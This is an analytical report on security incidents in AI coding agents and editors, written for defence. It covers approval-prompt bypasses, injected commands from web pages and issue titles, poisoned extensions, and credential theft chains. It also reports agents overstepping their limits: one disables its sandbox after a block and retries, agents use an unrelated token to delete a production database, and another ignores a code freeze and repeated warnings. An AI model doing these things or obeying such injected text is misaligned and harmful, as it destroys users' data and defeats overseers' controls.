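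The dates are hard to reconcile because Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, which is newer than 2.1.32. If Wiz tested 2.1.42, the prompt should already have contained the warning. The first warning may have covered only some files or some ways of writing to them, and separate tests from May 2026 suggest that Claude Code's protection was uneven.

### SymJack and the copy command

Those tests come from Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), published on May 26, six weeks before Wiz's research. Adversa tested command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, Cursor's CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and, in an update the next day, OpenAI's Codex. In each, a hostile project led the agent to propose what looked like a routine file copy, but the destination was a symbolic link to the agent's settings. Once the user approved it, the copy changed those settings so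 that a program chosen by the attacker ran the next time the agent started.

In SymJack, the agent used a terminal copy command instead of its file-editing tool. Warnings about sensitive files applied to the editing tool, while the prompt for a terminal command only repeated the command's text. A vendor could therefore fix GhostApproval by correcting the editing prompt and still leave the prompt for the copy command misleading. Something similar may have happened at Cursor, whose CLI was still vulnerable in a build from May 20, seven weeks after version 3.0 fixed the path check in the editor. Cursor closed Adversa's report as a duplicate of an earlier one about symbolic links.

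Google reached opposite conclusions about two similar reports. It fixed the Antigravity editor on May 22 but declined Adversa's report on the command-line tools, reasoning that a user who clones a hostile project and approves the command is attacking themselves. OpenAI, responding through its bug bounty program, called the report theoretical and also pointed to the user's approval. xAI and GitHub had not answered when Adversa published.

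Anthropic again rejected the report as out of scope, but Claude Code changed between versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129. Adversa says the newer version shows the file a copy will actually reach, but calls the patch partial because of its own detailed comparison. In that comparison, the new warning still named the link when the link led to the project's list of MCP servers. When the link led to the developer's SSH folder, the main question contained no warning, and the folder's name appeared only in the option to allow such access permanently.

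SecurityWeek sides with the vendors on one point, writing that SymJack "is not a bug within the coding agents", because the agents follow their instructions and the user could refuse the copy. But it also concedes that the user sees nothing to worry about, which seems to undo the argument, since being able to refuse protects users only if the prompt gives them some reason to refuse.

A better prompt would make no difference when nobody is there to answer it. Companies run coding agents on build servers, which test proposed changes automatically, and commonly set the agents to approve every tool call so that the work doesn't stall. Adversa warns that a stranger's proposed change could then trigger the whole attack on a machine that often holds deployment keys.

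### MCPoison and the entry that changed after approval

A prompt can describe an action correctly and still fail if the approval still applies after the thing the user approved has changed. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, showed this with Cursor's list of MCP servers in *CVE-2025-54136*. They called the flaw MCPoison.

Cursor prompted the user to approve each new entry in `mcp.json`, but tied the approval to the entry's name alone. In the demonstration, the victim approved a project's entry that contained a harmless command. The attacker then changed the command and kept the name. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt when the victim next updated or opened the project, and again every time the project opened.

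According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker needed either permission to change a project the victim was already using or some way to write files on the victim's machine. A dishonest colleague or someone who had stolen a colleague's account would have that permission. This requirement helps explain why Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* gives the flaw a score of 7.2, lower than CurXecute's. Tenable adds that nobody exploited either flaw before Cursor learned of it.

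Check Point reported MCPoison on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days later. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

This fix ties the approval to the text of the entry. That text may just point to the code that will run, such as a script in the project or a package that the server downloads when it starts. If an attacker changes the script, the entry stays the same, and Cursor would apparently not prompt the user again.

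It can be hard to guarantee that code stays the same after someone has checked it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) covers research by the company AIR on plugins for Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents let users pin a plugin, which is meant to restrict the agent to one reviewed version, identified by a fingerprint of its contents. AIR found that all four agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it, so an attacker could substitute other code. In Claude Code and Codex, automatic updates could deliver the substitute to people who already had the plugin.

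Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of patching it.

### CursorJack and install links

Cursor lets websites offer MCP servers through install links. Clicking a link opens Cursor, which shows the server's name and settings. It also warns that the server will run commands with the user's permissions. If the user agrees, Cursor adds the server and starts it.

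Proofpoint's *CursorJack* (2026) found that this warning was identical for every link, whether the server came from Cursor's own directory or a stranger's email. Cursor did not verify the publisher, so a link could use any name, including that of a well-known product. In January 2026, Proofpoint sent a phishing email that led to such a link and gained control of the test machine after one click and one approval. Proofpoint saw no way to skip the approval. Cursor closed the report as out of scope.

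Cursor's position is stronger here than Anthropic's was over GhostApproval. The prompt in Proofpoint's case showed the real command and accurately described its rights, so the user had a fair chance to notice the danger. But many people who install an MCP server can't judge a command by reading it and rely on knowing who made it. Cursor displayed a name it hadn't checked, which is arguably worse than displaying none.

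Proofpoint wants signed servers and verified publishers, as in app stores. It compares the problem to macros, the small programs inside Office documents. For years, attackers persuaded people to enable macros, until Microsoft began to restrict them in documents from the internet. A signature would show only where a server came from, and a verified publisher can still release a dangerous one.

Even the command shown in an approval prompt may be incomplete. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) reported on July 15 that Cursor's install prompt could leave part of a command out of view. Cursor acknowledged the cause but closed the report as a duplicate of one from April 27, and the flaw was still present in version 3.9.8 on the day Adversa published. Cursor had already fixed this prompt at least twice. An earlier version omitted the command's arguments (CVE-2025-54133), and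 in December 2025 the security company Cyata found that the prompt could show a trusted tool's name while Cursor ran other commands. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Cursor fixed the flaw Cyata found within two days.

Adversa AI acknowledges that such links make an attack only modestly more likely to succeed than ordinary phishing. It also surveyed other products and found that a link to OpenAI's Codex can fill in a request for the user to read and send, but does not run anything. Cursor could adopt a similar, simpler design for install links by adding the server in a disabled state, although users would lose some of the links' convenience.

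### Built-in browsers and the appeal to trust

Several coding products now include a browser so the developer can preview a web page and the agent can read it. In October 2026, the company Forever Security published a study of the browsers in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that each broke a rule that ordinary browsers enforce.

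In Cursor, a web page could hide a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent would read the command and ask to run it. The user had to press a single key to approve. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack did not work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1. In Copilot, a page could choose what the address bar displayed, so it could show a convincing fake sign-in form. GitHub fixed this on October 13.

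The flaws in Codex and VS Code were still open on October 29. Previewing a file from a hostile project could expose private files elsewhere on the disk. OpenAI had not answered Forever's July 27 report, and Microsoft declined the VS Code report because the user would have had to trust the project first.

Anthropic gave the same reason for declining Forever's report on Claude Desktop, filed on July 23. But it accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day, which also found that the preview could expose credentials to a hostile project. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* says Anthropic rated that flaw 8.7 and fixed it in version 1.30096.1, which Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates to August. The reports may have differed in detail or in the quality of their evidence, but both depended on a project that the user had chosen to open, so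 the user's trust alone can't explain why Anthropic accepted only one.

The vendors' appeal to trust is a weak answer to these reports. A developer who trusts a project has agreed that its code may run for some purpose, such as testing. Someone who then opens a report in a preview pane expects to look at it, and nothing on the screen suggests that it could read their SSH keys. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, goes further and says that the trust prompt gives "zero protection to the user", because everyone trusts projects when the agent is unusable otherwise. That is too strong for people who keep unfamiliar projects in restricted mode.

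### What a valid approval requires

An approval counts as consent only if the prompt appears before the action and shows its true target, and the approval covers only the exact content the user saw.

To show the true target, the editor has to follow every link and name the file it finally reaches. Wiz adds that a write outside the workspace should look very different from a normal edit, which seems right because few people read file paths closely. The editor also has to write to the file it named. A link can change while the prompt is on the screen, so the editor should check the location again after the user answers, and ask again if it has changed. For an MCP server, the prompt should show the full command and a verified publisher.

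The second condition should not apply to every write. Wiz says editors should never write to disk before the user agrees, but agents save ordinary edits immediately so that they can test them, and a developer can usually undo a bad change to source code. An Undo button is adequate for those edits. An editor should wait for approval if the file lies outside the workspace or can make another program run, because the damage may be done before the developer reacts.

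To meet the third condition, an editor could store a fingerprint of the approved entry and of any local script it starts, then check that both still match before each run. It could also require a fixed version of any package the entry downloads, and confirm that it received that version. Users would then see a new prompt after every routine update, so the prompt should at least show what has changed since the last approval.

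Terminal commands are the hardest actions to describe accurately in a prompt because, as the allowlist flaws showed, a command's text doesn't fully determine what it does. Adversa AI recommends treating copy and move commands as file writes and showing their real destination. That would have exposed SymJack, but it won't work for a script that may write to dozens of places. For such commands, the editor could use the sandbox to enforce the approval, allowing writes only to the locations listed in the prompt. If a link led somewhere else, the operating system would refuse the write, even though the user had approved the command.

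## Malicious extensions and stolen publishing credentials

The prompts, allowlists and sandboxes described so far restrict the agent but not the editor's extensions, the add-ons that developers install for things like support for another programming language, a new colour scheme or a second coding agent. Attackers have used extensions against real users several times since 2025. On October 29, 2026, attackers put an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's own marketplace, and as many as 5,000 users may have received it.

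### Extensions run with the developer's rights

VS Code and the editors built from it run extensions in a separate process under the developer's account. The separation stops a slow extension from freezing the editor, but it doesn't limit what the extension can read or change. Extensions have no permission system like the one that makes a phone app ask before it uses the camera. An extension meant only to colour keywords can also read SSH keys, start programs and contact any server. Restricted mode is little help, because a hostile extension can declare support for it.

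In 2025, a developer lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension called "Solidity Language" in Cursor. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, which reports an investigation by the security company Kaspersky, the extension copied the description and logo of a genuine one for Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. It had no useful features. It installed remote-control software and then a program that collects data from browsers, email and cryptocurrency wallets, which probably led to the theft. The attack did not require prompt injection or a coding agent.

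The developer had few signs that the extension was fake. It came from Open VSX, a public marketplace that supplies Cursor and several other editors. A search for "solidity" there listed the fake fourth and the genuine extension eighth, apparently because the fake had been updated more recently. The fake also showed 54,000 downloads, close to the original's 61,000. After Open VSX removed it, another fake appeared under the same name as the genuine extension. Its publisher's name differed from the real one by one letter, a capital I in place of a lowercase L, and the two letters look the same in Cursor's font.

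Those download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. Koi Security attributes the fake Solidity extension to a group it calls WhiteCobra, and it recovered the group's written plan. According to Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces*, the plan is to run a script until an extension shows 50,000 downloads. The fake extension's count is suspiciously close to that target. Koi linked 24 malicious extensions to the group. In August 2025, a cryptocurrency developer with ten years' experience reported that a malicious Cursor extension had emptied his wallet.

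Koi found that AI code editors recommended extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, so an attacker could have published a malicious extension under a recommended name. Cursor fixed this by December 1, 2025, about a week after Koi's report. According to Cyber Security News, Google closed the report twice before acknowledging the problem and releasing a partial fix on December 26, and Windsurf never replied.

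### Keys that any extension could read

In *CursorJacking*, Paz reports that Cursor kept users' API keys and session tokens in an ordinary local database instead of the operating system's protected storage. (An API key lets a program use an online service, such as OpenAI's models, at the key owner's expense.) Any installed extension could read the database without the user seeing anything. The security company LayerX, which found the flaw, built an extension to demonstrate it and gave it a severity score of 8.2. There is no sign that an attacker has exploited the flaw.

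Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but said that users must define their own trust boundary. It argued that an extension has access only on a machine where the user installed it, and that any other local program could read the same files. Cursor had not fixed the flaw when Paz wrote. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident database, also lists some of Cursor's credential problems as unresolved in April 2026.

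Protected storage would make it harder for a hostile extension to steal the keys in the database, and password managers and browsers have long taken the same precaution against other programs on the machine. It might not stop the theft completely, because the extension runs as part of the editor, which is allowed to read the keys. Cursor is also right that protecting one database would not make a hostile extension harmless, since the extension could still take the developer's SSH keys or the passwords in a project's configuration files.

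Cursor's claim that the user has given the extension permission is the weaker part of its answer. The user makes a single decision, whether to install the extension, based on its name, logo and download count. Cursor does not ask a user who installs a colour scheme whether it may read their API keys. In October 2026 even a careful choice was not enough, because the extension had the right name and came from the right publisher's listing.

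### Eleven hours in October

The altered Claude Code extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, CNA reported the next day. It had the same identifier as the genuine extension, and Cursor's marketplace delivered it as a normal update. Cursor's first notice listed version 2.1.313 as affected, and the company later added version 2.1.312 for Windows and macOS.

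Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes an analysis of a malicious Claude Code extension by Phorion, a Mac security company. The attackers had put their code at the start of the extension's main file, so it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The code added the attackers' key to the machine's list of accepted SSH keys, as in the GhostApproval tests. It also opened a connection from the machine to the attackers' server, which let them connect back even if a firewall blocked incoming connections.

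The code also sent the attackers the machine's name, the user's name and email address, and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold passwords or cloud credentials. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, thought the list would show the attackers which machines to go after first.

Much of this attack failed. The planted key works only if the machine's SSH service is on, and turning it on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines. On macOS, a mistake in the attackers' code also often made it skip that step. The lack of administrator rights therefore gave some protection, but not to Macs whose owners had already enabled remote login. It also would not have stopped an extension from copying source code or cloud tokens.

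Cursor's figure of 5,000 is the maximum number of users who could have received the altered versions. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) stresses that it is not a count of confirmed infections. The number of machines the attackers logged in to is not publicly known. Unlike in the demonstrations in earlier sections, criminals ran their own code on other people's computers.

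Uninstalling either version does not fully clean a machine, because the code left separate programs running. Cursor published clean-up instructions and advised users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace any credentials accessible from those machines.

### Cursor's marketplace or Open VSX?

Help Net Security initially reported that Phorion had found the altered extension on Open VSX, but added in an October 30 update that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this and said the file was in Cursor's marketplace. The initial report seemed plausible because Microsoft reserves its marketplace for its own products and Cursor gets extensions from Open VSX instead.

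Cursor later investigated and agreed with Sharma. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the attacker put the files directly on the cache from which Cursor serves extensions. The cache stores copies so that the marketplace does not have to fetch the original for every user. Cursor says that Open VSX was not compromised.

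Cursor's account should be accepted because the company controls the cache, could examine it, and had no motive to falsely shift the blame from someone else's marketplace to itself. So people who got the extension from Open VSX through another editor, such as Windsurf, were not exposed. Microsoft made a similar statement about its marketplace and about npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and said Anthropic had confirmed that its own systems were not compromised.

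### From a supplier's key to the marketplace

In a reconstruction published on November 13, Cursor traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company it used to train and run models. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to an online storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the bucket's contents.

The key could only read data, a sensible restriction for a supplier, so the attacker could not change anything there. But its access was too broad, because it opened an archive that consisted mostly of records from 2025. It is hard to see why Fireworks would still have needed all of them in October 2026. Theft with a valid key is also hard to notice. Uber, which had set up a similar storage area for Fireworks, lost drivers' licence details in the same month. In a legal filing quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses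 exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber said its alerts did not go off because the intruder's credentials were valid.

The bucket contained records of coding-agent sessions from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, the Cursor setting that keeps a user's data out of model training. Some records included unmasked API credentials. A password can end up in such a record even if the developer never types it. If the agent opens a configuration file while looking for a bug, the file's contents go into the prompt, and a session log may preserve them. A supplier could therefore read a secret months after the agent had used its permission to read it for a few seconds.

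According to Cursor, the exposed records affected less than 0.05% of users, and the exposed credentials less than 0.01% of customers. For an editor with more than a million daily users, 0.05% is still about 500 people.

Some of the credentials then let the attacker into online services that Cursor's staff used. These credentials probably came from employees' sessions, since a customer's keys would not normally give access to Cursor's internal tools. Cursor had kept the unmasked records too long, and at least some of the credentials in them still worked when they should not have.

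The internal services held more data than they needed. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* lists archived code not used in production, support data, usage figures, summaries of conversations with agents, and credentials that customers had once sent to support. A support team may need a customer's key to reproduce a fault, but it has no reason to keep the key after closing the case.

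The exposed internal data also included the credential that mattered most to other users, which could write to the marketplace's cache. Cursor's monitoring had noticed the intrusion by then. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* says that Cursor revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials, but that the attackers already held the publishing credential. If that order of events is right, the credential remained valid after a clean-up meant to remove this kind of access. Replacing every stolen credential is hard because a company must first work out everything an intruder has read.

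The publishing credential was also too powerful. Cursor may well need an automated process that fills the cache with copies from Open VSX, but whoever held this credential could replace another company's extension without that company's involvement. Apparently nothing compared the cached copy with the one Anthropic had released. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Sharma told Help Net Security. If the editor had refused to install the update without a valid signature that only Anthropic could produce, access to the cache would not have been enough to get a fake update installed.

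The last weakness was the extension's broad permissions. Claude Code needs them because it is a coding agent, so a user could hardly have spotted the altered copy by the access it had. Sharma suggested watching the extension's behaviour instead, since a coding extension has no reason to add SSH keys. That could catch this attack, but a version that quietly read files would look much more like normal agent activity.

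Cursor says the attack did not reach its production systems, its app, its official updates, customers' code repositories or the data of people who used Privacy Mode. It has since stopped using Fireworks to run models, replaced credentials, rebuilt the marketplace and redeployed its production systems as a precaution. It detected the attackers' last activity on November 1, three days after it removed the extension.

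### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks suffered two intrusions in October, which reports sometimes treat as one. It discovered the first on October 6. Someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to read environment variables that customers had stored for test jobs. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks initially found no access to customers' datasets or models, but later said the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models in a limited set of accounts. Uber dates the theft of its data to October 7, so the theft was part of this first intrusion.

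The second breach began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The Russian business site Инк dates the provider's security problem to October 23 and the intrusion into Fireworks' machines to the next day, which would explain why other outlets give one date or the other. The attackers ran their own jobs on those machines and exposed more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they gained access to tens of thousands of files.

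Public sources do not establish which intrusion exposed Cursor's key. UNN mentions Cursor among the partners working with Fireworks on the consequences of the second, which weakly suggests it was that one. The dates are consistent with either. If the key leaked on October 24, the attackers had five days to get from the bucket to the marketplace, which is quick but possible.

Which intrusion exposed the key would affect how much Cursor is to blame. Fireworks notified the customers it knew to be affected by the first intrusion between October 7 and 9. If Cursor was among them and the key was still valid afterwards, Cursor missed a clear reason to replace it. If the key leaked in the second intrusion, Cursor had only days to react and may have had no warning.

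For two weeks the connection between Fireworks and Cursor was only a rumour. Alex Stamos, the head of security at Cognition, said on a podcast that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers get into Cursor. There was reason for caution, because he called the information preliminary and Cognition owns a rival editor. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) noted on November 7 that neither Fireworks nor Cursor had confirmed it. Cursor's report confirmed the connection six days later. Rojas's account of November 20 does not change this sequence of events.

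Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had a similar loss through Fireworks. The attackers obtained transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI features. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* says the transcripts mostly lacked names and account numbers but kept whatever people had typed, which could include passwords and API keys. Removing names protects privacy to some extent, but a thief can still use a working key without knowing who owns it.

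### Amazon Q and an over-scoped build token

In July 2025, an outsider added a change to the public code of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, and Amazon's release process included it in version 1.84.0. The extension had close to a million installations. Amazon's security bulletin attributes the incident to a GitHub token in the configuration of its automated build service. The token had more permissions than the service needed, and the outsider obtained it and used it to make the change.

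The addition was a prompt. It told a coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, so the attacker was relying on the agent's existing permissions to do the damage. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running and that it changed nothing in any customer's environment. It revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The incident has a CVE (CVE-2025-8217), but the harm to users was apparently nil, and only because the attacker made a mistake. (The attacker claimed in the press to have wanted to embarrass Amazon, which can't be checked.)

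A build service has to read source code to produce a finished program, but it doesn't normally need to change the source. If the token had been read-only, the outsider could have stolen only code that was already public. A reviewer at Amazon could also have caught the change before release, but review works only if people do it every time, whereas a read-only token limits access without anyone having to remember a step.

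### Cline and the agent that sorted bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent, available as an editor extension and a command-line program. Its developers sorted GitHub issues with another agent, which was based on Anthropic's Claude and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and its title went into the agent's prompt.

In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan described how a stranger could use Cline's sorting agent to reach its publishing credentials. The sorting job did not hold the credentials, but it shared a cache of build files with the job that published new versions. An injected instruction could lead the agent to plant a file in that cache, and the publishing job would later use it. Khan had reported the problem at the start of January and published on February 9 after getting no useful answer. Cline then quickly removed the sorting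 agent and began replacing its credentials.

Cline revoked the wrong token, and on February 17 someone used the one that still worked to publish an altered version of its command-line program on npm. That version stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. It installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, without asking the user. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the harm was limited, but the attacker could have chosen any other program. The Cline editor extension was not affected.

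Of all these cases, Cline's is the closest to the flaws in earlier sections. The sorting agent was a confused deputy. To suggest labels for bug reports, it needed only to read the reports and perhaps write the labels, but it also had access to a command line and to a cache that a publishing job trusted. Cline's developers had kept the credentials out of the agent's job and may have thought this was enough. The shared cache made that separation useless, much as a file written inside Cursor's sandbox could be dangerous when a program outside the sandbox ran it.

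In both the Cline and Cursor cases, the developers had already begun replacing credentials when an attacker published using one they had missed. The attacker in the Amazon case did not need a credential left over from a replacement, because Amazon's token allowed direct changes to the released code.

### What attackers did with the keys they stole

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs, using a token they obtained by exploiting an automated job that anyone could trigger by proposing a change. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026), based on a report from Google, describes how the attack reached one company. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which triggered an update that ran a program to steal credentials. The program used an AI tool already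 on the machine to help search for them.

The stolen credentials included a GitHub token, which the attackers used two days later to extract secrets from the company's build system. Those secrets led to a role in its Amazon cloud account that Google called "overly permissive" because it could create other roles, including administrators. The attackers made themselves administrators less than 72 hours after the first theft. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code repositories public. The attack began with an employee's editor extension, but most of the damage came from the cloud role's ability to create administrators.

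Attackers also steal keys to AI models, which they use at the owner's expense or resell. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers, including Fireworks, that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. Many of the attackers were after these keys. Wiz found no single vulnerability behind the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to one group.

Infobae reports Wiz's timings for two companies whose keys leaked through one of the platforms. In both cases, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes. Heavy use started on the fourth day in one case and the seventh in the other, and the two thefts together consumed more than $100,000 of model use at list prices. Replacing the keys within three days would have avoided nearly all of that cost. It would not have stopped an attacker like the one in the Cursor incident, who used each stolen credential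 to find the next, because the attacker could still use any other credentials already collected.

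## Agents that deleted production data without any attacker

Several attackers in the previous section used credentials that allowed more than their purpose required. A coding agent can do similar damage with such a credential by mistake. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Nine months earlier, an agent on the development platform Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the working system. Both companies got their data back, but the rental businesses had to work without much of theirs for part of a weekend.

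### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted it on X the day after the deletion. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before customers see them. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

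To delete the storage volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface that lets other programs send Railway instructions. According to Crane, it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. He had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one deletion request, which took nine seconds by Crane's count. The volume held the production database, which customers were using.

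Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it.

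### What Railway recovered

Crane at first believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports, based on accounts from both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, that Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes once the two men were in contact. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters. He does not specify which copies Railway used.

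Much of the harm therefore came from the delay. Crane alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Until its data is restored, a rental business cannot use it to serve the customers at its counter.

### Crane, Railway and Cursor on who was at fault

Crane blames both vendors. He says that Cursor's advertised protection against destructive actions did not work, and that Railway accepted a deletion without confirmation, stored backups with the original data and issued tokens that can do anything.

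Railway accepted part of this. It now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups. It has promised to make a token's access clearer when a customer creates it. But it disputes that every token has full access. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token.

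Railway is right about the token, but a narrower one might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works, not on which actions it allows. If Crane needed to manage web addresses for the live service, even a token for that one project could perhaps have deleted the project's storage. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Customers asked for more precise tokens in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum.

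Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company after the recovery. In a separate case on Cursor's forum, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff said that the agent runs commands when the user asks it to or when the user's auto-run and allowlist settings permit it.

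The biggest gap in Crane's account is that he doesn't say which run mode he was using, or whether Cursor showed him an approval prompt before the agent sent the request. If he had turned on automatic approval, he had removed a check himself; otherwise, Cursor has a failure to explain. A sandbox could also have blocked the request, unless Railway's address was on its list of permitted sites.

### Replit's code freeze

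Replit is an online platform where an agent writes applications and the company hosts them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it and posting about the results. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze. According to SaaStr, the agent also kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

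This agent could reach the live data from the start, without looking for a credential, because the development version of the application used the same database as the live one. SaaStr had not realised this.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and did not blame the customer. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began giving each application separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a test release that followed the backlash.

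Replit also worked on its rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, and on a mode that lets the agent discuss a plan but not change anything. Its current documentation on checkpoints and rollbacks says that each saved state includes the database's contents. Brewster and Chávez describe versioned databases and isolated sandboxes built for the same purpose in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*.

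Separating the development and production databases is the most important of these changes, because a mistake during development then cannot reach customers' data. But this protects only data in databases that Replit manages. Replit's documentation on development and production warns that an application may use a different database if the developer has connected one themselves.

### Three causes that need different fixes

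Both incidents started when the model made a bad decision. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and deleting storage was a strange way to fix a credential. Crane points out that he was using Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so a vendor could not tell him to buy a better one. In July 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Better models may well make such mistakes rarer, but a company can't know in advance which task will produce the next one.

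The bad decision led to damage because the agent had a credential that allowed more than its task required. PocketOS's agent was working on staging and didn't need access to production. If the agent had been unable to access the token, or if the token had worked only for managing web addresses, the same decision would have led to an error, and the agent would have had to try something else or ask.

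Railway then carried out an apparently irreversible action in one step. Whether an action can be undone often depends on the service, since Railway treated the same deletion as reversible on its website but final through its API. Abdelwahab explained that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out their requests immediately. That is a reasonable argument against asking for confirmation, which would stop a script that has nobody to answer, but a poor one against a delay, because the script can carry on while Railway keeps the data for two more days.

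Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a message to the owner's phone. An ordinary "are you sure?" would offer little protection, because an agent that tries to delete a volume can also answer yes. For most deletions, the delay seems the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the mistake beforehand, and PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes.

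A delay on deleting volumes would not have helped Lemkin, though, because Replit's agent deleted data inside a database that stayed in place. Recovering from that requires an earlier copy of the data. Restoring a copy discards whatever customers have entered since it was made, so one from an hour ago is far more useful than one from three months ago. The developer's own files need backups too. In *Critical incident*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that an agent had left the project and deleted their Documents folder. According to the reply, Cursor's protection for files outside the project, like VS Code's, did not cover terminal commands.

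### Why a written instruction is not a permission

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in his conversation with the agent. It could make a deletion less likely but could not prevent one, because the database never received the instruction. It carried out the agent's command, which came with a valid login.

A permission is a check that another program makes when a command arrives, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has concluded. Replit could have enforced the freeze by switching the agent to a login that could read the live database but not change it, which would have made the eleven warnings unnecessary.

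Instructions also fail when their wording is too narrow. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. That wording doesn't cover deleting a Railway volume, which is not a Git command. A sensible colleague would have understood that the rule was about destroying things, but a rule that depends on good judgement is weakest when the model's judgement is poor.

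People can also mistake an instruction for a setting. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a Cursor user had typed something like "Do not run destructive commands" into a box among the auto-run settings. The box's location made it look like a control, but its contents were apparently just given to the model as text. The box later disappeared from the settings, while auto-run stayed on. The user then asked how to phrase a Git command, and the agent ran a different one that wiped out hours of work.

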